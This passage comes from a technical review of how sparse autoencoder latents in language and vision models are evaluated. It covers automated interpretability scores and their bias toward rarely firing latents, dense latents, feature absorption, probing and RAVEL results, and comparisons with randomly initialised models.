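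"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" reports that as the L1 penalty varied, the number of active latents traded off smoothly against unexplained variance, without the plateau that Conjecture's researchers had found in synthetic data. The paper interprets this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition. The dictionaries also lost information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. In the feed-forward layers, so many latents died that a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons might have fewer than half of its latents active enough to score.

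This scoring left out rare latents too. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent that fired in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens each, or 3.2 million tokens in total. A latent that fires on one token in a million would fire about three times in that sample and get no score.

Templeton and colleagues trained three L1 dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predicted their values on new text, and the latents were significantly more interpretable. The sampled latents came from the narrowest dictionary, which had few dead latents, so this test can't show whether the wider dictionaries, which had much lower activity rates, also had better latents.

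Some latents represented quite abstract concepts. One fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers set it to a high value, the model reported an error in code that had none, so the latent's effect on the model's behaviour matched its description.

Weak activations were less specific than strong ones, as in the one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding small activations to zero can make latents more specific without raising the reconstruction error much. The rounding also lowers L0, but the latents become more specific only because it removes unreliable activations, and the dictionary's directions don't change.

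### How rare firing changes the scores

Automated scores depend on both how often a latent fires and how well its description fits. Suppose a description correctly flags every token on which a latent fires, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tokens. The table shows how the description would score on random text at three firing frequencies.

| Firing frequency | Accuracy of the description | Accuracy of always guessing "inactive" | Correlation between description and latent |
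|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.71 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.999% | 0.10 |

The description is equally good in each row. Rare latents look easy to explain when scored by accuracy, because even an empty description is almost always correct, but hard to explain when scored by correlation, because the false alarms, though few, far outnumber the true activations.

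In the automated test by Bricken and colleagues, a constant guess of zero would have been right on 88% of the random examples for the average latent and 54% for the average neuron. They had deliberately added many examples on which the latent was active, and then tried reweighting the results to match how often each kind of example occurs naturally. This put nearly all the weight on tokens where the latent was inactive. Many latents' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues note that, under this weighting, a description can do well by almost always predicting zero, and even a small rate of false alarms lowers the score a lot.

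SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes an automated interpretability score that measures accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines this score as the share of held-out sequences for which a language model correctly predicts whether a latent is active. The score therefore depends on what fraction of the sequences activate the latent.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how a polysemantic latent could pass such a test. Suppose it fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. In that case, a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score because it correctly predicts that the latent fires on none of the sampled tokens. A latent that fires on nearly every token has the opposite problem,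 since the sample may contain no token on which it is inactive.

Researchers have tried several ways to address this. Cunningham and colleagues repeated their scoring on random fragments only. All scores fell considerably, but SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. They think this version underrates the SAE because its latents fire less, as the correlations in the table would suggest. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adjusts its scores for firing frequency, which varies by many orders of magnitude between latents.

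*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measures interpretability without using descriptions of the latents. A language model sees four examples that activate a latent and one intruder that does not, and has to identify the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time, regardless of how rarely the latent fires. The four activating examples all come from the same tenth of the latent's range of values, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. The method was developed on TopK SAEs, but it does not depend on how an SAE produces zero activations.

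Even with a fair test, researchers have to choose which firing frequencies to sample. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies an intruder test to a model of protein structure. An earlier comparison in the project found no differences because matching latents by firing frequency had placed them all in a high-frequency band, where almost none were clearly interpretable. The researchers then sampled 150 latents from three lower-frequency bands. Of the 141 suitable for testing, 61 scored significantly above chance. The uninterpretable latents in the protein model were the ones that fired often, unlike in the one-layer language model, where they were the ones that fired very rarely.

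### Latents that fire on many tokens

Frequently firing latents are not always mistakes, which makes a low activity rate a less reliable guide to disentanglement. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are mistakes. They studied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and trained their own TopK SAEs, but did not study any SAEs with an L1 penalty.

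They first tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. They took an SAE trained on layer 25, removed the space spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead, dense latents appeared again. Longer training didn't remove them either. The activations therefore seem to contain directions that are in use most of the time, contrary to what the argument from sparsity assumes.

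Many dense latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compare the encoder templates $w$ and dictionary directions $d$ of latent $i$ with those of every other latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The score is close to 1 if some other latent has an opposite template and an opposite direction. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the SAEs contained no such pairs. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A pair of opposite latents can represent a single quantity that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. One of the two is then active on most tokens, so L0 is high even though the pair represents only one quantity.

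Some of these quantities are easy to name:

- **Position.** Some latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text.
- **Word type.** In early layers, some latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- **Next letter.** In layer 25, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. They make up 20% of that layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 in total. Together these add at least 10 to the average L0.
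- **Uncertainty.** Some latents lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one pair of them made the model's predictions less spread out, so the model appears to use that direction to regulate its confidence.

Another group of latents is less clearly monosemantic. One opposite pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of such a pair and asked a language model judge which side's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs where this worked best, the judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. The directions may represent whichever topics are active in a text, in which case no single concept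 would describe them, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent a general property that is hard to describe.

The study's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also note that because dense latents are so often active together, they could span the right space without matching the model's own directions, which is the same problem as with rotated axes. How often latents fire also depends on the dictionary's design. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, a dictionary whose latents could only be on or off had more latents that fired extremely often than a version with continuous values, and its most frequent latent fired on over half of all tokens.

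### Changing the penalty but not the activity rate

SAEs differ from neurons in many ways, so a TopK SAE allows a cleaner test than comparing the two. Researchers can add a sparsity penalty while keeping $k$, and so the activity rate, fixed. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) did this with SAEs of 8,192 latents on three vision models and two image collections.

An ordinary TopK SAE leaves the latents that just miss selection unconstrained, because they don't affect the reconstruction. Jacquier and colleagues apply an L1 penalty to those values only:

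$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\;\sum_{i \,\in\, A,\; i \,\notin\, S_b} a_i^{(b)}$$

Here $a_i^{(b)}$ is the value of latent $i$ on image $b$ before selection, $S_b$ is the set of $k$ latents selected for that image, and $A$ contains the latents selected for at least one of the $N$ images in the batch. The penalty excludes selected values, so it doesn't shrink them directly. It also excludes latents that aren't selected for any image in the batch, which avoids pushing unused latents further towards permanent inactivity.

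The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. The gains were largest on a vision transformer trained to classify images. The table shows that model's results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| $k$ | Activity rate | Variance explained, without and with the penalty | Monosemanticity, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
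| 32 | 0.39% | 77.6%, 78.0% | 0.346, 0.474 |
| 64 | 0.78% | 80.8%, 81.0% | 0.239, 0.309 |
| 128 | 1.56% | 83.9%, 83.9% | 0.155, 0.193 |

Within each row, the two SAEs have the same activity rate and nearly the same reconstruction quality, but the penalty raised monosemanticity by a quarter to a third or more. The gains were much smaller on the other models. On SigLIP2, an image-text model, the score at $k = 32$ rose only from 0.586 to 0.594.

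Monosemanticity also rose as $k$ fell, which supports the usual belief that sparsity helps. But in five of the six combinations of vision model and image collection, the penalised SAE with $k = 64$ scored higher than the ordinary one with $k = 32$, despite having twice the activity rate.

Jacquier and colleagues checked the result with class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. For the model in the table at $k = 32$, the penalty raised average purity from 0.244 to 0.384. However, purity also depends on how often a latent fires. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 in each class. At $k = 32$ the average latent fires on about 195 images, so a latent that fires that often can't have a purity above 50/195, or 0.26. At $k = 128$ the limit is 0.06. Lowering $k$ therefore raises the possible purity even if the latents are no cleaner.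 The penalised average of 0.384 is above the limit for an average latent, so many latents must fire less often than average, and some of the gain may come from a more uneven spread of activity across the dictionary.

The coherence measure of Filus and Pokuciński has a similar bias. For each pair of images that activate a latent, it divides the number of latents active on both by the number active on either. In their tests, TopK SAEs with $k = 10$ scored significantly higher than those with $k = 32$ or 64, while $k$ made much less difference for BatchTopK SAEs. Two images that share only the latent being scored already get $1/(2k-1)$ if $k$ latents are active on each. That is 0.053 for $k = 10$ but 0.008 for $k = 64$, so part of the TopK result may be arithmetic. (They count a latent as active only above its average value in training, so the exact figures will differ.)

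Filus and Pokuciński designed their measure to avoid a different bias, which affects scores that use a separate vision model to measure how similar images are. Some vision models place all images close together. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, and SAE latents scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. Such scores can be used to rank two SAEs if both are scored with the same vision model, but their absolute values mean little.

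### The latents that contribute most

An average over the whole dictionary treats a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same as one that contributes to every reconstruction. Zhang and Wang instead measure each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input:

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right]$$

One evaluation covered more than 600 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs, including standard ReLU SAEs. Although the dictionaries had thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some SAEs.

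One test of monosemanticity avoids the problem of rare firing by showing a language model a latent's description and three examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of its activation range. The model has to rank the examples by activation strength, and a random guess would be correct one time in six. In a trial on 80 synthetic latents, the correct description scored higher than one with the middle and high examples swapped for all 80. On tests that measure only whether a latent fires, the correct description scored higher for at most 22.

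The quarter of latents with the highest dominance scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it persisted when Zhang and Wang matched latents by firing frequency and when they changed the models that wrote and judged the descriptions. The gap was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs and 1.1 for standard ReLU SAEs, while gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference.

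Sparser SAEs tended to have more concentrated activation, including in 17 of 18 combinations of design and width on GPT-2 Small. In an L1 SAE, soft thresholding could cause this. If two latents would have values of 1.0 and 0.3 without a penalty, the stronger one supplies 77% of their total. Subtracting 0.2 from each leaves 0.8 and 0.1, which raises the stronger one's share to 89%. A stronger penalty can therefore lower L0 by removing weak latents while increasing the strong latents' share of the activation, whether or not the strong latents are monosemantic.

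Dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate other latents' directions. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as partners if their dictionary directions had a cosine above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many partners as the average active latent. Partners can fire in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call sharding. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only seven in common. Yet their directions had a cosine of 0.74 and had similar effects on the model's output when added to its activations. Sharding keeps L0 low and leaves few latents dead, but it divides one direction among several latents, much as a dictionary can divide the colour red among latents for red triangles and red squares.

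Delisle and Tan also separately scored the 100 latents with the largest effect on predictions in TopK SAEs for each of eight language models. One additional model described the latents, and another used the descriptions to tell activating text from random text. They measured the chance that an activating example gets a higher score than an inactive one, which does not depend on how rare the activations are. On Pythia-1.4B the average was 0.551, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.732 when unusually large activations bypassed the SAE, which then no longer had to represent them. Scores also rose on GPT-2, the other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

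The choice of scorer mattered almost as much. When the describing and judging models were swapped, the same Pythia-1.4B latents averaged 0.669 before the change and 0.743 after it, so the apparent improvement fell from 0.181 to 0.074.

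## Tests against labelled concepts in language models

Researchers can test a latent more strictly if they choose the concept first. For example, they can label every word in a text that begins with S, then check whether some latent fires on all of those words and on nothing else. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. The activity rate measures neither. If a latent that fires on every S word stops firing on a fifth of them, its recall falls to 80%, but its activity rate also falls, which looks like an improvement if a lower rate is taken as a sign of disentanglement.

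Labels exist for only a small share of the concepts in a language model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests requiring labels examine only a fraction of each dictionary's latents.

### Feature splitting

A narrow dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a wider one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fired on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L".

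One test for splits is to train a classifier for a letter on one latent, then on two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, it counts as part of a split. Sparser SAEs had more splits per letter.

Each of the two latents has low recall for the letter L, but together they cover it. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify and a user may want the finer distinction. However, the dictionary is not compact, since no single latent captures the letter.

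### Why the penalty favours gaps

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a general feature $g$ means "starts with S" and a specific feature $s$ means "the word *short*", so every input that contains $s$ also contains $g$. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are orthogonal unit vectors.

A faithful dictionary has one latent for each direction. On the word "short" both latents fire at 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 norm is 2. If the merged direction $(g+s)/\sqrt2$ replaces the direction for $s$, one latent at a value of $\sqrt2$ reconstructs "short" exactly, so L0 falls to 1 and the L1 norm to 1.41.

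The saving requires the general latent to stay silent on "short" while still firing on other words that begin with S. These encoder templates achieve that without any biases:

$$w_{\text{general}} = g - s, \qquad w_{\text{merged}} = \sqrt2\, s$$

| Input | General latent | Merged latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ (another word with S) | 1 | 0 | $g$ |
| $g + s$ ("short") | 0 | 1.41 | $g + s$ |

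Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the one with the gap has a smaller sparsity penalty and so a lower loss. The general latent's dictionary direction is still exactly $g$, so a test that compares only directions would count the feature as recovered.

Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for every intermediate degree of absorption. In their version the merged direction isn't rescaled to length one, so the L1 norm falls all the way to 1, which overstates the saving for an SAE with unit-length directions. With the rescaling, if the merged latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the general feature, the L1 norm on "short" is

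$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

The L1 norm falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers an L1 penalty, whereas L0 falls only at $\delta = 1$, when the general latent becomes inactive.

They also trained L1 SAEs with four latents on four orthogonal features. The general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the general one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution, and the general latent missed a fifth of its feature's occurrences. Average L0 falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and the activity rate from 10% to 8.75%.

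Absorption was only partial when the strength of the general feature varied. The merged latent can't adjust the two strengths separately, so the general latent fired weakly as a correction, at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption also weakened when the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, because a merged latent would then add the general feature when it was absent. In a follow-up toy experiment, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped such a weakly firing general latent from firing at all.

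Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$, trained on twelve features of which about 2.14 were active on average. With absorption, the SAE needs 1.90 latents on average, which is within the limit of two.

### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same gaps in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. They prompted the model to give a word's first letter and trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the activations at that word. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder template was most similar to the probe. These latents never matched the probes' F1 score, so the activations held information about first letters that the single latents did not capture.

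In an SAE with an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of the model, one latent fired on most words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

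Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect disappeared once the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the "short" latent carried, and a user who watched only the S latent would have missed it.

To measure how common this is, they count a word as absorbed if three conditions hold:

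- The probe recognises the letter, but all of the letter's main latents are silent.
- Another latent has the largest effect on the model's answer, by a clear margin.
- That latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter. The rate rose as SAEs became sparser and wider. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

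The measure misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature, so it probably underestimates absorption. Absorption may be unusually severe for first letters, because thousands of specific words each imply the same general feature.

A low absorption rate can also be misleading, since a latent that fired on every word would never miss one it should fire on, so precision matters too. Latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The F1 score, which balances the two, was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

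### What Matryoshka SAEs changed

Gaps in general latents increase the loss more in a Matryoshka SAE, because the first part of its dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose the general latent is in that part and the merged latent is not. On the word "short", the first part has a squared error of 2 if the general latent does not fire and 1 if it does, so training now favours firing.

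Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000, on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. Absorption increased with dictionary width in every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and above an L0 of 200 they often lost their lead on the benchmark's tests. Their advantage on the test of removing unwanted concepts did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this small model represents the labelled concepts too weakly for the test to work.

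Another remedy is to force each encoder template to equal its dictionary direction, as Cunningham and colleagues did. In the worked example, the general latent's template would then be $g$. This template scores 1 whether or not $s$ is present, so no bias could turn the latent off only on "short". In toy experiments, tying the weights this way removed absorption even when ten features shared nine dimensions, though the SAE no longer reconstructed its inputs perfectly.

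### Probing for 113 concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of concepts than first letters. Its 113 yes-or-no classification tasks include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether a text mentions a living room. The researchers used Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs.

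For each task, they found the $k$ latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. They mostly used $k = 16$ or 128. The alternatives were five ordinary methods that work directly on the activation vector, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the ordinary methods improves results. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, first with SAE probes among the options and then without them. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average score on new examples. Including them brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the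 other. When some labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

SAE probes also often generalised worse when the type of text changed. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test texts because it did not fire on the French phrase at all, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

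The results also depended on the baseline. An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that could also use all the tokens.

One result did favour SAEs. On a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than ordinary logistic regression, though their overall accuracy was about the same.

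These results are evidence against using SAEs for classification, but weaker evidence about disentanglement. An ordinary probe can combine every entry of the activation vector, so it measures whether the information is present, regardless of whether separate units carry it. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

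Probes that use several latents can also hide entanglement. In Chanin's tests on synthetic data, probes with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE, even though the latents' directions only partly matched the true features.

### Where L1 SAEs rank

The suite of Karvonen and colleagues includes ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, so it can show whether the original design separates concepts less well than its successors. Two of its tests remove latents and check what else changes:

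- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned a person's profession from data in which profession and gender go together. Removing the latents for gender should make it better at judging the profession alone.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the latents for one class, such as one profession. This should damage the classifier for that class and leave the others unaffected.

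On Gemma-2-2B, every other design beat the L1 SAEs on both of these tests, on absorption and on the attribute-swapping test RAVEL. L1 SAEs were also the worst at preserving the model's predictions, but they did about as well as the others when used to remove the model's knowledge of a subject.

On single-latent probing, however, L1 SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest. Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar comparison with 16-latent probes on SAEs from the same suite. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

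The two removal tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, deserve little weight. Chanin found that when each test removed 500 latents, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes them worse. When the tests removed only ten, a perfect synthetic dictionary still scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, and targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how well the directions matched the true features.

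RAVEL and a version of probing on the 113 datasets gave much more repeatable scores. The clearest evidence that L1 SAEs separate concepts less well therefore comes from RAVEL and from absorption, which Chanin did not audit.

### Changing one attribute of an entity

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests disentanglement most directly, because it changes one factor and checks that the others stay the same. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with attributes such as country, language and continent.

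Suppose a language model is given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". Researchers replace the part of its activation thought to encode the continent with the corresponding part from a text about Tokyo. The model should now output "Asia". After the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is their average:

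$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 16,384 latents on Wikipedia sentences, then used a linear classifier to pick the latents for each attribute.

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
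| L1 SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Distributed alignment search learns a set of directions by training on the replacements. The multi-task version also trains them to keep the other attributes unchanged.

The SAE clearly beat principal components, which also find directions without labels. Its 48.6% is the average of its cause and isolation scores, not the share of attributes it separated. A replacement that changed nothing could average up to 50%, with a cause score near 0 and an isolation score of up to 100%. Selecting more latents or directions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, so a method has to improve this trade-off to score well above 50%.

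Two things besides entangled latents can lower an SAE's score. The SAE's reconstruction error changes the activation even where the researchers intended no change, while most of the other methods can reconstruct the activation exactly. The language model itself may also entangle attributes, since even the supervised methods could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL by training a mask that selects which latents to transfer between entities. In Chanin's repeated runs on a JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, the cause score averaged 67.6% and the disentanglement score 70.6%. Because the disentanglement score is the mean of the cause and isolation scores, this implies an isolation score of about 74%, so roughly a quarter of the checks on other attributes failed.

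### Removing latents and forcing them on

Researchers may be able to change a concept through a latent that doesn't detect it. Bal's July 2026 audit separates detecting a concept from changing it, using TopK SAEs with $k = 4$ and $k = 13$ on the toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions.

Bal tested detection by giving the network inputs that contained only one feature and setting the matching latent to zero. Specificity is the fall in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. To test control, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent and measured the rise in the same way. In the final version of the experiment, the sparser SAE ($k = 4$) had a median specificity of 134 for removing a feature and 38 for forcing a latent on, compared with 68 and 17 at $k = 13$.

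Some pairs of features share one latent because the network stores them as opposite directions. The latent fires for only one feature in each pair, and removing it had no effect on the other. But pushing the latent to a negative value produced that other feature, with a specificity between 143 and 310. A monitor based on the latent would never detect this feature, although someone could use the latent to control it.

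The audit's abstract reports that up to 77% of features that passed a standard recovery test had a latent that never fired for them. But this figure comes from 17 of the 22 features in the first $k = 13$ SAE, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the test, which required a cosine of at least 0.9. After retraining, 18 features passed, and three of those (17%) had a latent that never fired. The pass rate also differs greatly from the 11% average in Bal's earlier comparison at $k = 13$, so the results depend heavily on the training run.

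Bal applied the same method to a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, estimating a direction for each of 83 concepts from eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the concept direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. The median removal specificity for the seven was 1.6. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Poor estimates of the concept directions may explain some of these failures, because each estimate used so few prompts.

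### How the scores move with L0

The tests disagree about whether sparser dictionaries are better. The table gives the L0 at which each test had its best scores.

| Test | Type of SAE | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| First letters, precision | JumpReLU | Low |
| First letters, recall | JumpReLU | High |
| First letters, F1 score | JumpReLU | 25–100, depending on layer |
| Absorption | Seven designs, including L1 | High |
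| Probes with several latents | JumpReLU | High |
| Single-latent probing | Seven designs, including L1 | Moderate for most, above 200 for L1 |
| RAVEL | Seven designs, including L1 | Above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Seven designs, including L1 | Above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Seven designs, including L1 | Moderate |
| Removing or forcing latents in a toy network | TopK | 4 rather than 13 |

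By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often made latents easier for a language model to describe. They suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise. In a dictionary of 65,000 latents, that is an activity rate of roughly 0.08% to 0.23%, while RAVEL scores were better at rates above about 0.6%.

A low L0 suited the toy network because only about one of its features was active at a time. Language models probably have many more active at once. Probes in *Sparse but Wrong*, for example, were most accurate at an L0 near 200.

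Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs do worse on RAVEL because they have to combine several concepts in each active latent. This fits absorption and the example of colours and shapes, where combining factors lowers L0. But SAEs with a higher L0 also reconstruct activations more accurately, and better reconstruction should by itself help keep the model's other answers unchanged. Comparing SAEs that differ in L0 but have the same reconstruction error would help separate the two explanations.

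## Comparisons with random baselines and repeated training

A score on any of these tests is hard to judge without knowing what an SAE would score if there were no learned structure to find. Researchers measure this with a null model, in which they remove that structure and repeat the whole procedure. If the null model's code is just as sparse and its latents look just as interpretable, neither property is evidence that the original SAE found something the language model had learned.

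Researchers can train an ordinary SAE on a randomised language model to test whether a score depends on what the language model learned. They can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE to test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

### Language models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues made a null model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model, which kept the values but removed the arrangement that training had produced. Many latents of an SAE trained on the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does on its own.

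Narrow dictionaries trained on the real model also had single-token latents, such as one that fired on every word beginning with the token "P". A single-token latent can therefore come from either kind of model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random models on a much larger scale. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on five versions of each:

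- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn from a Gaussian that matches the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix;
- a model with redrawn weights but the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never gets the same vector twice.

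The activity rate can't distinguish these five versions because the TopK design fixes it. On Pythia-6.9B, it is 32 out of 262,144, or 0.012%, for both the trained model and the noise control.

Heap and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then use the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated each latent. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased. Trained and random models were also generally closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the noise control. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results on the two models where they tried it.

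The noise control scores near chance even though it keeps the trained weights, while models with random weights and consistent embeddings score well. The scores therefore seem to depend more on each token having its own fixed vector than on what the layers learned.

One latent from the untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Another, from a model with randomly redrawn weights, fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. A description that names the word predicts very well when such a latent fires, but the latent doesn't track any one meaning.

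Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained from random models. For each latent $i$, they take its most strongly activating examples and calculate the share $p_{i,t}$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_{i,t} \log p_{i,t}.$$

Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token, and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower, and later layers did not produce more complex latents.

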